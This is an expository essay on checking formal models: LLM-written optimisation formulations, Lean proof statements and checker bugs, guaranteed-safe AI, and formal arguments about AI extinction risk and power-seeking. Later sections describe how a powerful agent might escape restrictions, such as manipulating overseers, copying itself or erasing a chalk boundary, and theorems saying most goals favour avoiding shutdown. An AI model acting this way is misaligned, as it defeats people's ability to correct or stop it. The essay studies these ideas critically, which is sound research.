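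Li and Hai also prove that such tests can't detect a missing limit that doesn't affect the answer in any test case, or a consistent mistake in a single number. Suppose the workshop's formal model includes the wood but has the profit on a chair as 200 instead of 20. Its answer still improves when chairs become more profitable, as it should, so changing that number alone doesn't reveal the mistake.

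Swapping all the figures for tables with those for chairs does reveal the error. A faithful formulation would return 600 either way, because only the names have changed. The faulty one returns 5,000 before the swap and 6,000 after. The test works only if the two products play the same role in the problem.

Avoiding false alarms depends on knowing the role of each number, such as whether 40 is a limit on hours or a minimum order. In ordinary use, a language model has to work out these roles from the text, and it sometimes misreads them. Li and Hai examined flagged formulations whose values matched the reference and traced only 23.2 per cent of the flags to real structural defects. A further consistency check removed most of the false alarms caused by misreading.

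### Asking easier questions

*VERISIMPL* (Abdul Rahman, Andrade Cuellar and colleagues, 2026) uses the solver to replace the hard question of whether a formulation is right with easier questions about specific cases. In one example, a faulty formulation divides a timber company's storage limit of 200,000 by 10,000, so it allows only 20 units. The solver produces three cases, with stocks of 19, 20 and 21 units. The formulation rules out a stock of 21, but the language model finds nothing in the original description that rules it out, and this disagreement exposes the error.

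A second kind of question tests the objective. The same faulty formulation counts storage costs several times. The solver supplies the purchases, sales and stocks, and the language model only has to calculate the profit. It counts storage costs once, so its figure differs from the formulation's. The system tests up to ten candidate formulations with such questions and keeps the one with the most consistent answers.

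The method doesn't generate a question about a limit that the formulation omits, but a question about another limit may reveal it by chance. Suppose the formulation omits the workshop's limit on wood. To test the limit on hours, the solver might produce a plan for 40 chairs, and a language model that checked the description carefully would find that there isn't enough wood. The method relies on the language model interpreting a concrete case more accurately than it wrote the general rule, so it can't catch a misreading that affects both.

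Abdul Rahman and colleagues also ask the language model to solve the whole problem without code. When its answer matches the solver's, the formulation is very likely right, but the two answers match on relatively few problems.

### Comparing two formulations logically

A language model often writes a formulation first as mathematics and then as code. *ORSMT* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) checks whether the two versions describe the same problem. Its software searches for a plan that one version allows and the other forbids, or two plans that the versions rank differently. For example, if the mathematics includes the limit on wood and the code doesn't, only the code allows a plan to make 40 chairs. If the search proves that no such plan or pair exists, the versions are equivalent, even if they use different variables.

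They applied this to 18,204 outputs from six sizes of Qwen2.5, an older family of language models. The mathematics and the code were equivalent in 7,867 cases and contradicted each other in 1,905. In most of the rest, one of the two was missing or unusable.

ReLoop's test flagged only 181 of the 1,897 contradictory pairs on which it reached a decision, or 9.5 per cent, and passed the others. This comparison is slightly unfair, because the code may be right when the mathematics is wrong. But Zhang and colleagues' totals imply that at most 343 of the 1,905 contradictory outputs had the right answer, so most of those that passed were wrong. The test rarely raised a false alarm, flagging 0.4 per cent of equivalent pairs, far from the 54.9 per cent that Li and Hai found using their own version of the test on other problems. Neither figure is a safe guide for a new user.

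Another method, Opt-Verifier, uses a language model to judge the formulation's structure. It flagged 86.9 per cent of the contradictory pairs, but also 58.2 per cent of the equivalent ones. A planner who acted on these flags would often repair formulations whose code already matched the mathematics.

Logical comparison shows with certainty whether the mathematics and the code match, but not whether they fit the problem. If both omit the wood, they still match. After Zhang and colleagues repaired the outputs, the mathematics and code matched in 88.2 per cent of cases, but only 40.2 per cent had the right answer. When they added their method to OptiMind, a stronger system for writing formulations, matches rose from 74.3 to 96.8 per cent, while right answers rose only from 62.1 to 62.8 per cent.

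The software can also compare a formulation with the description, but a person or program must first translate the description's requirements into logic, and that translation may contain the same omission. Translating mathematics for the proof checker Lean raises the same difficulty. The method also handles only formal models with linear relations, and it decided just four of the 14 largest problems within ten seconds.

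Some errors appear only when a formulation interacts with others. *OptiLoop* (Xu, Wang and Dinh, 2026) studies organisations that agree on a shared plan without revealing their costs. Each runs its own formal model, and a coordinator adjusts prices until their proposals match. A supplier's formulation may return sensible plans on its own but offer fewer goods when the price rises. Testing each formulation in a short negotiation with a trusted partner, then repairing it, raised the share with the right objective value from 66 to 93 per cent on 40 test scenarios. A formulation that passes is adequate for dealing with that partner, but another might expose other faults.

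### Requirements that nobody wrote down

If the manufacturer's description never mentions that each machine needs a motor, comparing the formulation with the description won't reveal the omission. Bouscary and colleagues look for unstated requirements like this one in the changes people make to the solver's plans.

One correction rarely identifies the missing rule. When the planner changes three machines and no motors to two of each, the missing rule could be *x* ≥ *y*, but a limit of two machines would explain the change equally well. The two rules lead to different plans when the factory grows. With a production limit of 15 and a handling limit of 6, the true rule, *x* ≥ *y*, gives three motors and three machines, worth 21, while the false one gives four motors and two machines, worth 18.

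The TACIT method combines several corrections with a language model's general knowledge. The language model can suggest that machines contain motors, which the numbers alone don't show, and an optimiser checks whether the proposed rule accounts for the corrections. In 30 of 38 scenarios, TACIT recovered a formulation that leads to the right decisions, compared with 23 for the best alternative. The method assumes that each corrected plan is the best one under the true rules, so it would learn less from a planner who corrects plans hastily. Some of the experiments relax this assumption.

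Human modellers omit such requirements too. Bouscary and colleagues note that much of what experts know about their work never reaches the people who write the formal model, and the bus times in Jefferson County show how serious the consequences can be. But these studies give no error rate for professionals working from the same descriptions. The faulty reference answers in older benchmarks show that careful preparation doesn't guarantee a correct formulation, but they are a poor measure of professional work. A consultant can visit the factory and ask where the motors come from, whereas a language model in a benchmark usually gets a fixed text and can't ask anyone questions. Nobody can say whether 7.3 per cent is better or worse than normal practice until people and language models work on the same problems with the same chance to ask questions.

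## Does a checked proof show that the real problem was solved?

Mathematicians who use Lean have an advantage over planners who use a solver, because a formal mathematical statement can match the informal one exactly, though someone still has to check that it does. For example, whether a number is prime depends only on the definition of a prime.

### What Lean checks and what it leaves to the reader

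A small part of Lean called the kernel checks every step of a proof. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) explain in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* that the kernel's guarantee covers only the formal statement. Readers must therefore check the statement, the definitions it uses and the assumptions behind the proof.

Readers can check that the formal statement matches the real problem without reading the proof, which matters when the proof is enormous. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the language model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, and nobody has yet written a readable version. According to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, the organisation that develops Lean and the Mathlib Initiative, named after Lean's main mathematical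 library, checked that the code states the right hypothesis. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a blog post, notes that researchers now use Lean proofs to claim a theorem before they write it up. Until they write it up, the formal statement is the main thing other people can read.

*The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) shows how small a mistake in a statement can be. The extreme value theorem says that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. A set of real numbers is compact if it is closed and bounded, such as the numbers from 0 to 1 with both ends included. Here are three attempts to state the theorem for a function *f* that is continuous on a compact set *K*.

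| Version | Extra condition | Conclusion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | *K* is not empty | There is an *x* in *K* such that, for every *y* in *K*, *f*(*y*) ≤ *f*(*x*) | True |
| Condition missing | None | The same | False |
| Quantifiers swapped | *K* is not empty | For every *y* in *K*, there is an *x* in *K* such that *f*(*y*) ≤ *f*(*x*) | True but trivial |

Without the condition that the set is nonempty, the statement is false, because the empty set is compact but has no point where *f* could reach a maximum. Swapping the quantifiers lets *x* depend on *y*, so the conclusion holds for any function on any set, because *x* can be *y*. This includes *f*(*x*) = *x* on the numbers strictly between 0 and 1, where the function has no maximum.

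Lean accepts all three as well-formed statements. People who try to prove the false one will fail, and will probably find out why. The trivial one is more dangerous because it has a very short proof, which Lean will correctly accept.

Definitions can also mislead a reader who assumes they match ordinary usage. In Lean, dividing by zero gives zero, and so does subtracting 3 from 2 if both are natural numbers. Mathlib also defines the "inverse" of any non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which this matters. The informal statement is that a non-empty set of square matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. In the Lean translation, the set containing only the zero matrix meets both conditions but doesn't contain the identity. Three human reviewers scored this translation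 10, 5 and 2, so at least one saw nothing wrong.

The assumptions are easier to check, because Lean can list every axiom a proof depends on. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* describes a program, Comparator, that rejects any proof using more than Lean's three standard axioms. This stops a solver from assuming the result. Comparator also compares the theorem, and every definition it depends on, with a trusted copy, so a solver can't make a problem easy by redefining one of its terms. But someone has to write the trusted copy, and Comparator can't check whether it is right.

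### How often is the statement wrong?

Language models now write many formal statements. Zhang and colleagues asked eight systems to translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. A translation passed if Lean accepted it as well formed and two language models each gave it at least 9 out of 10 for having the same meaning as the original.

The best of the eight was GPT-5.2 with tools for looking up definitions and testing its drafts in Lean. Its translations compiled for 87.2 per cent of the statements but passed for only 57.7 per cent. Three people reviewed the 67 translations that compiled but failed. A majority confirmed 54 of them as real errors and judged the other 13 faithful. So for nearly a quarter of the textbook statements, the system wrote Lean that compiled but had a different meaning from the original.

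When GPT-5.2 could test its drafts in Lean, it produced almost three times as many good translations, but also many more that compiled and failed. With no tools, 54 of its translations compiled and 45 passed. With Lean's feedback as its only tool, 203 compiled and 127 passed, so the number that compiled but failed rose from 9 to 76. As with code for solvers, a system can use error messages to make a statement compile, but not to make it faithful.

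Two later language models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, did much better, even without tools. About 95 per cent of their translations compiled, and GPT-5.2, now the only judge, accepted 83 per cent for each model. Claude Opus 5.5 and another language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, reviewed the 54 rejected translations and classed only 4 as translation errors. They attributed most of the others to mistakes by the judge, and some to false or ambiguous textbook statements.

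No human checked these 54 verdicts, and Claude Opus 5.5 was partly reviewing its own work. But there is some independent evidence that the judge was at fault. In nine cases, GPT-5.2 gave different grades to two translations that Lean proved equivalent.

Zhang and colleagues explain why a judge's rejections become less informative as translators improve. Let *e* be the share of compiling translations that are wrong, *f* the share of right ones that the judge rejects, and *m* the share of wrong ones that it accepts. The share of rejections that are real errors is then

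*e*(1 − *m*) / [*e*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *e*)*f*].

If *f* and *m* are both 10 per cent, and 30 per cent of the translations are wrong, 79 per cent of the rejections are real errors. If only 1 per cent of the translations are wrong, only 8 per cent of the rejections are real errors. The newer systems' full error rate is unknown because nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted. The textbooks are public, so the systems may have seen them in training.

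Another way to test a statement is to check what follows from it. The extreme value theorem implies that any particular continuous function has a maximum on the numbers from 0 to 1, but the version with swapped quantifiers does not. Mohammad and Sheikh used such consequences to test statements, most of which they had altered on purpose. At a false-alarm rate of 3 per cent, their method detected 89.6 per cent of the altered statements, while a language model that judged the statements directly detected 63.3 per cent. But a language model also writes the consequences and translates them into Lean, so it could misread the original in the same way twice.

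Wrong statements also remain in the benchmarks used to compare theorem-proving systems. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five benchmarks and got 4,833 warnings. In 398 cases the software proved that something was wrong, for example by finding a counterexample or showing that the assumptions contradict each other. Many of the versions are copies of one another, so the same defect may be counted several times, and these figures aren't an error rate.

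Such defects can make scores too low or too high. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave two systems 20 problems with proven defects, neither solved any. After the researchers corrected the statements, one system solved three and the other solved two. A statement that is weaker than intended can raise scores instead, because it is easier to prove.

### Misstated Erdős problems

Open problems are especially hard to state correctly because no proof exists yet to expose a mistake. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection of 7,559 Lean statements, started at Google DeepMind. Contributors have corrected 291 misstatements in it. An audit of 100 statements used for testing found at least 14 that did not match their sources. Seven differed only slightly, four were impossible to prove and three were weaker than intended.

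The translation may be mistaken, or the source may be vague or wrong. All three have happened with problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

In problem 480, the translation was wrong. The problem concerns an infinite sequence of numbers *x*₁, *x*₂, … between 0 and 1, and asks whether infinitely many pairs *m* and *n* satisfy

|*x*ₘ₊ₙ − *x*ₘ| ≤ 1/(√5 *n*).

The formal version required *m* to be nonzero, when it should have required *n* to be nonzero. If *n* is zero, the left side is zero, and so is the right side, because Lean treats division by zero as zero. Every *m* then works. The mathematician John Baez noted that Aristotle, a theorem-proving system from the company Harmonic, found a trivial proof of the misstated version.

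Part of problem 741 was too vague because it didn't specify which kind of "density" it meant. A set's density is roughly the share of whole numbers that belong to it. As one counts further, this share may settle at a single value or keep fluctuating. Adamczewski and Bloom report that an AI system disproved the conjecture for sets whose share settles, and proved the version that uses the upper limit of the fluctuations. The version that uses the lower limit is still open.

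In problem 124, Erdős's own wording was at fault. Aristotle solved the problem in November 2025. In a discussion preserved in Zulip Chat Archive's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects Erdős's problems, said that the proof was correct and answered a question Erdős really had asked. But Erdős had also asked a harder version in an earlier paper, and the proof did not appear to address it. Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who explained that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis, so the problem followed from a known result.

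Ammanamanchi and colleagues treat problem 124 as a case of faulty formalisation, but this seems wrong. The Lean statement did contain an unintended extra condition at first, but Aristotle's proof didn't use it. The problem was easy because of how Erdős stated it.

Ordinary written proofs can miss the intended problem too. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) graded 200 prose answers that an AI system gave to Erdős problems. Of these, 63 were technically correct, but only 13 answered the question Erdős meant to ask.

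*Formal Conjectures* uses theorem-proving systems to look for misstatements. If a system suddenly proves or disproves a famous open problem, someone checks whether the problem was stated correctly. Contributors also add simple facts that should follow from each new definition, and prove those first.

It also helps if other people wrote the statement before the proof existed, because then nobody could have adjusted it to fit the proof. Mathematicians used statements already in the collection to confirm two major results of 2026, a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and a solution to the Hopf problem.

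### When the checker is wrong

A bug in the checker can lead Lean to accept an invalid proof even when the statement is right, so it is a separate problem from a wrong statement.

In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits published *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*, an example based on a bug in a Lean function that extracts part of a text. If someone asked for a single byte at an extremely distant position, the function's logical definition returned an empty text, but its compiled code returned the whole text. A user could therefore prove that the same result was both empty and not empty. Since any statement follows from a contradiction, the user could then prove Fermat's Last Theorem.

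The bug was not in the kernel. The trick relies on a command that makes Lean accept the output of compiled code as correct. This adds an axiom to the proof's list, so Comparator would reject the proof. Lean's developers fixed the bug within five days.

A bug in the kernel is more serious, and one came to light in July 2026. IT之家's *AI 辅助"推翻"考拉兹猜想失败，Lean 4.32.2 修复内核漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Ramana Kumar, an expert in formal verification, used AI to produce an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture. Kumar then found that the same method could make Lean accept a plain falsehood. Lean's developers released a corrected version on the day they received the bug report.

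Running a proof through several checkers protects well against such bugs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that versions of the kernel exist in several programming languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. This doesn't help if the statement being proved is wrong, since every checker would receive the same statement.

### From equations to the physical world

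The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. In September 2026 OpenAI proved that, according to these equations, a smooth external force can start a fluid moving from rest so that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each of seven problems, one of which concerns these equations. The official statement of that problem lists four alternatives, and the proof establishes two of them. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the statement, told Quanta Magazine he was "thrilled that the problem was solved". The proof doesn't settle whether the same can happen without an external force.

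The Lean statement came from *Formal Conjectures* with only technical changes, so there is good reason to think it matches the original problem. But the Lean proof does not verify the paper that OpenAI published with it. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the paper and the Lean proof do not correspond. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its systems may have found two different proofs.

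The theorem also doesn't mean that water can reach infinite speed. The equations treat a fluid as continuous, but water is made of molecules, so the equations would stop describing water accurately long before its speed became infinite. Although mathematicians can define the equations, we need measurements to find out how closely water follows them.

Verified software depends on the physical world in a similar way, because it runs on real computers and networks. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three systems that coordinate several computers, each with a machine-checked proof of correctness, and found 16 bugs. Some of the bugs crashed servers or gave users wrong results.

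The researchers found no bugs in the verified rules for coordinating the computers, although they looked for them there. Eleven of the bugs were in the unverified code that connects those rules to the operating system and the network. In one case, the proof assumed that a message would never arrive twice, but on the real network it could. Three bugs were in the specifications, and two were in the tools that checked the proofs.

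The study shows the limits of verification but also supports it. The proofs seem to have kept errors out of the part they covered, which programmers find very hard to get right. The study also showed where to look for the remaining errors. The researchers built a testing tool that concentrated on the edges of the verified code, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

AI has since made verification take much less work. In his talk *Lean* (2026), Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, described how a general-purpose AI system translated the compression library zlib into Lean, then proved that compressing any file smaller than 1 GiB and decompressing it returns the original. This guarantee is valuable because it rules out a compressor that corrupts data. But the theorem would also hold for a program that left every file unchanged, which would be useless as a compressor. The translated library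 also passed a set of ordinary tests, which can check things the theorem leaves out.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want similar proofs about what AI systems do in the world. David Dalrymple and colleagues set out the idea in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their proposal has three parts:

- *A world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. Here the term means a formal model that people can inspect, not a representation inside a neural network.
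- *A safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable.
- *A verifier* produces a proof, which others can check, that the AI system meets the specification if the world model is right. The proof may establish only that the probability of harm is below some limit.

Suppose a warehouse robot must not hit a person who steps out 1.5 metres in front of it and stands still. In the world model, the robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and then slows by 2 metres per second every second. At a speed of *v* metres per second, its stopping distance in metres is

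0.1*v* + *v*²/(2 × 2).

At 2 metres per second the robot's stopping distance is 1.2 metres, so the verifier can prove that the robot is safe at that speed. If a wet floor halves its braking force, the robot needs 2.2 metres to stop and hits the person. The proof is still valid, but only for a dry floor.

The main objection to the proposal is therefore that the guarantee is only as good as the world model. Smith made a similar argument about programs in 1985. Andrew Dickson developed the objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), arguing that proofs are about symbols, not the physical world. Dickson added that the threats people fear most involve systems, such as the human body, that nobody can describe in enough detail for a strong guarantee.

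Dalrymple and colleagues accept that the guarantee depends on the world model, but reply that the model doesn't have to be complete or exact. It can include uncertainty and be conservative. For example, the robot's world model could allow for any deceleration between 0.8 and 2 metres per second squared when the robot brakes. At 1.4 metres per second, the robot would then stop within 1.37 metres even in the worst case. The proof would cover the wet floor without anyone having to predict when it will be wet.

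They also propose checking the world model while the AI system is running, and switching to a simpler, safer controller if observations contradict it. For instance, the robot could measure its braking at every stop and slow to a crawl if the figure fell below 0.8.

This answer works well when somebody has thought of the uncertain quantity and the robot can measure it. It is much weaker when the world model leaves something out. If the person runs towards the robot instead of standing still, the robot may not observe anything that contradicts its world model until they collide. But a world model that allowed for everything might not permit the robot to move at all. The proposal is most convincing for narrow systems in surroundings that engineers can measure, and least convincing for general-purpose systems that deal with people. Even for those systems, people can at least read a written world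 model and dispute it.

In 2024 the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency launched a £59 million programme, led by Dalrymple, to develop this approach. By late 2026 the verifier was the most advanced of the three parts. AI systems can write proofs millions of lines long and Lean can check them, so writing proofs is much less of an obstacle than when the proposal appeared. But better proof-writing does not establish how slippery a floor is or which effects on people are acceptable. Guaranteed safety is still a research goal for general-purpose AI systems acting in the open world.

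## What must a formal model contain to tell us about the danger of a powerful optimiser?

A formal model of a disaster that has never happened is much harder to check than a robot's world model, which engineers can check by measuring how slippery the floor is. Some researchers fear that a very powerful AI system with slightly wrong goals could cause human extinction. Nobody should test this directly, and Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) point out in *Extinction Risks from AI* that even indirect experiments usually require building powerful systems, which would add to the risk if it is real. They therefore ask which formal models could help assess the argument that this risk exists.

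### A rocket aimed at the Moon

They explain their method with an imaginary dispute. Alice has built a rocket and is sure that it will land on the Moon. Bob argues that it will miss, because it is pointing straight at the Moon, which will have moved by the time the rocket gets there. A full simulation of the flight would settle the matter, but Alice and Bob may not know enough physics to build one, and they need much less to test Bob's argument. Their formal model must include the directions of the Moon and the rocket, the Moon's movement, and the time the rocket takes to reach the Moon's original position.

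Suppose the rocket flies in a straight line at 10 kilometres per second. It needs almost 11 hours to cover the 384,000 kilometres to the Moon, and by then the Moon has moved nearly 40,000 kilometres, more than ten times its own diameter. This formal model is inaccurate because it leaves out gravity, but it is adequate for testing Bob's argument. A model with a stationary Moon would predict a hit no matter how accurately it described the engine.

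Bob's three steps don't mention the Moon's diameter, but without it nobody can tell how far the Moon must move for the rocket to miss. So a formal model can include everything an argument mentions and still not contain enough to test it.

### The argument for extinction

Kovarik and colleagues apply this method to what they call the weak version of extinction-level Goodhart's law, the hypothesis that pursuing almost any goal specification to the extreme would lead to human extinction. It extends Goodhart's law, which concerns measures that fail once people optimise them, to failures that cause extinction. The version is "weak" because it applies only to unlimited optimisation. It doesn't specify how much optimisation would be dangerous, or whether any system will ever be capable of that much.

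Their argument for the hypothesis has four steps. People can't specify exactly what they value, because concepts such as "happiness" and "being alive" are hard to define in terms of physics. A faulty goal gives a powerful agent reasons to disrupt its surroundings, since it can use almost anything as a resource. Enough disruption would kill everyone, because people depend on their bodies and their environment. Finally, restrictions on the agent would fail.

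They illustrate the last step by imagining people who draw a chalk circle around a powerful robot and tell it to stay inside. The robot could persuade someone to carry out its plans, build a helper from its own parts, rub out the chalk, or manipulate its overseer in some unforeseen way.

A formal model can test this argument only if it can represent what each step depends on.

| Step in the argument | What the formal model needs | Example that fails |
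|---|---|---|
| People can't fully specify their values | Human concepts that are not basic elements of the environment | An environment with two actions labelled "help" and "harm" |
| Almost anything can become a resource | Surroundings that the agent can alter or dismantle | Gather Town, a virtual conference venue whose parts are inert |
| Extreme disruption kills everyone | Outcomes that stand for human extinction | Coast Runners, a boat-racing game in which the worst outcome is a crash |
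| Restrictions fail | At least one of these: other agents that respond flexibly, a way for the agent to copy itself, restrictions that exist inside the environment, or dynamics unknown to the agent's designer | A copy of the Earth built inside the game Minecraft |

The chalk circle is part of the environment, so the robot can rub it out. Simple thought experiments often place the agent's goal outside the universe, where the agent can't tamper with it.

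Whoever chose the formal model must also have tried to make it at least roughly accurate. The rules of chess accurately describe a game of chess, but not a war between two medieval kingdoms. Without this condition, anyone could invent an environment whose rules lead to extinction, which would show only that AI would be dangerous if the world worked that way.

A rigorous theoretical answer also requires the formal model to be solvable. Kovarik and colleagues call a model solvable if an outstanding team of experts could find a strategy for each goal under study and prove that it is nearly optimal. Simple decision problems and some variants of poker meet this standard, but the real world doesn't. The other conditions all make the standard harder to meet, because they add people, objects and possible strategies for the experts to consider.

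### Two toy environments

Researchers often test learning systems in a gridworld. Suppose a robot moves one square at a time on a 5-by-5 board and must reach a marked square without entering lava. The robot has at most 25 possible positions, so anyone can find the shortest safe route and prove it is the shortest. But this gridworld meets none of the other conditions. The designer's wishes are defined in terms of the same squares that make up the environment, the robot can't take the board apart, and no outcome represents extinction. The robot is also alone, and its designer knows every rule.

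Coast Runners is a slightly better model. A system trained to score points in this game learned to drive its boat in circles instead of finishing the race. The system's designers had not foreseen this, so the game partly meets the condition about unknown dynamics. "Playing well" is also harder to define than staying out of lava. But the game's makers weren't trying to represent the dangers of AI, and the worst outcome in the game is only a crash.

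Coast Runners is good evidence for a narrower claim, that a system may exploit a badly chosen score. But neither its circling boat nor the gridworld's harmless robot is evidence about whether powerful systems are safe or would kill everyone. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about incomplete proxies can't test the whole argument either, because it takes a list of what people value as given.

### Invisible to science?

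Kovarik and colleagues conclude that a formal model that meets all the conditions may be too complicated to solve, and that experiments may be too dangerous because they might require increasingly powerful systems. Current scientific methods could therefore be unable to confirm or rule out the risk of extinction caused by AI. They take no position on whether the risk is real.

They say each condition seems to add a lot of complexity, but they have not proved that the conditions conflict with keeping a model solvable. They drew the conditions from one argument about one danger, a misaligned agent with unlimited power to optimise, though they expect similar arguments to need similar conditions. They accept that researchers might divide the question into parts and study each with a manageable formal model.

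Their standard of solvability also seems stricter than necessary, because mathematicians can sometimes prove what optimal strategies have in common without finding any of them. The best-known theorems about AI systems seeking power do this.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Their environments have finitely many states, and a goal is a reward function *R*, which assigns a reward to each state. Let *V*(*s*, *R*) be the greatest total reward an agent can expect when it starts in state *s*, if each step of delay multiplies the weight of a reward by γ, a number between 0 and 1. Then

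Power(*s*) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × the average over *R* of [*V*(*s*, *R*) − *R*(*s*)].

The subtraction removes the reward for the state the agent is already in, which it can't change, and the fraction converts the total into a reward per step.

Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that is permanently switched off stays in one state, so its power is the average reward of that state, 1/2. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in either gets the larger of two rewards, which averages 2/3. With ten states to choose from, its power is 10/11.

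The main theorems start from any reward function and shuffle its rewards among the states in every possible way, so they don't depend on random rewards. "Most" goals favour one action over another if at least as many of these shuffled versions favour the first action as favour the second.

For example, suppose a warehouse robot can switch itself off for good, or stay on and settle at either the charging point or the loading bay. It maximises its long-run average reward. Rewards of 3, 2 and 1 can be arranged across the three final states in six ways. Switching off is best in the two arrangements that give it the 3, and staying on is best in the other four. If the robot had ten places to settle, staying on would be best in ten-elevenths of the arrangements.

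Turner and colleagues prove that, in this sense, most goals give such an agent a reason to avoid a shutdown state it can never leave, if it could settle in other states instead. They apply the result to Pac-Man's movement rules, without the usual scoring. If a ghost catches the player, the game ends on a single final screen, while staying alive keeps thousands of outcomes available. Most ways of rewarding those outcomes therefore favour staying alive, and the proof doesn't require working out how to play the game well.

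The theorems cover optimal strategies in environments the agent can fully observe, but trained systems are rarely optimal. Turner and Tadepalli extend the results to many ways of making decisions that are not optimal, and to environments the agent can only partly observe, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. Turner has since said that focusing on optimal policies is a misleading way to think about AI safety.

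These theorems can't test the whole argument for extinction. They could apply to an environment that includes people, but the proofs don't involve people, and no outcome represents extinction. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal policies tend to gather resources at other agents' expense, but say they don't yet understand when seeking power, in their sense, would take power from others.

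### Is this the power that people fear?

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the formal sense of power is much broader than the kind of power people fear AI systems will seek. In the formal sense, an agent gains power whenever it becomes better able to achieve its goals, whatever they are, so even an agent that wants to save the whales would seek power. People fear something more specific, that AI systems will permanently take control away from humanity. An agent can also have a use for something without being willing to do anything to get it. Thorstad has many uses for money but would not rob a bank, even with no chance of getting caught, because other things matter too.

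Thorstad adds that the result about shutdown supports a later step in the argument. It could help explain why people might fail to stop an agent that was already pursuing a catastrophic goal, but it doesn't explain why the agent would have that goal.

Another objection concerns how the theorems count states. Suppose the warehouse robot's designers replace the "off" state with what Thorstad calls Dreamland, a set of harmless states in which it does nothing but count sheep. The robot can move freely within Dreamland but never leave. If Dreamland has 1,000 states and the warehouse has ten places to settle, Dreamland is best for 99 per cent of the shuffled goals. If the theorems predict behaviour, designers can remove the danger by giving their systems a Dreamland. But if a sensible robot would regard all those states as much the same, counting states is a poor guide to what it will do, and the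 original result about shutdown has the same problem.

Thorstad also doubts that shuffled goals reveal much about real agents. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, and could not easily have ended up with these values reversed. If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, three-quarters of the 24 possible arrangements rank a crime highest, but this doesn't make Thorstad any more likely to commit one.

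Designers don't choose reward functions by shuffling, either. The earlier paper *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) concludes that theorems which ignore the designers' choices show at most that designers need to use some judgement. Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this. They acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but think it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

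Thorstad is more optimistic, because language models already understand much of human morality. When asked to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, GPT-4o refused to infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. This is weak evidence about behaviour, since a system can give the right answer in conversation and act differently during a long task.

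### A narrower claim about power

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends part of the original claim. The agent in Tarsney's model faces a series of choices and chance events, and follows the strategy with the best expected result. It has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities for the final outcomes. Tarsney proves, for several versions of this definition, that if we know nothing about an agent's goals, it is more likely to choose the option with more power than the one with less.

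In the simplest version, one option lets the agent do everything another allows, and more. The more powerful option is then at least as good for any goal. Thorstad's Dreamland is not an objection to this version, because the argument doesn't count states. If the less powerful option would let the agent enter Dreamland, the more powerful one would too.

Many options can't be ranked this way. Suppose there are ten outcomes. Option A lets the agent rule out one outcome and makes the other nine equally likely. Option B lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 1/4 and leaves each of the others at 1/12. An agent that is happy with every outcome except one should choose A, which guarantees success, while B succeeds 11 times in 12. An agent that wants only one particular outcome should choose B, which gives it a 1/4 chance instead of 1/9. Nobody can predict which option an agent will choose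 without information about its goals.

Tarsney's results are more useful for predicting what an agent will do if it has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most goals would make such power attractive, unless the agent's other prospects were already very good or seeking power required giving up too much. An agent surrounded by others of similar strength has much less to gain from seeking power, and may lose a lot by trying.

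An agent can have power in this sense without taking it from anyone else. If a group of friends would all accept whatever pizza toppings any one of them suggested, each has absolute power over the pizza. They become rivals for power only when they want different toppings and won't give way. Tarsney leaves open when an agent would benefit from disempowering others, and doesn't claim that real AI systems will have random goals.

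Tarsney and Thorstad agree that many agents would benefit from being better able to achieve their goals. They differ more over how much this should worry people. Tarsney thinks even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent will seek power is more than enough reason for concern. But we can't get that probability for a real system from the theorems, because it depends on which goals training produces.

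### Can an optimiser stay inside its task?

All these arguments assume an agent that acts in the world, but many optimisers only search for answers to a formal problem. A chess program compares moves by the positions they lead to. Its formal model contains only chess positions and moves, with no people, computers or off switch. The model is therefore useless for studying extinction, and the program can't plan to harm anyone. On this view, searching harder only makes the program better at chess, and a system that searches only for proofs is equally harmless.

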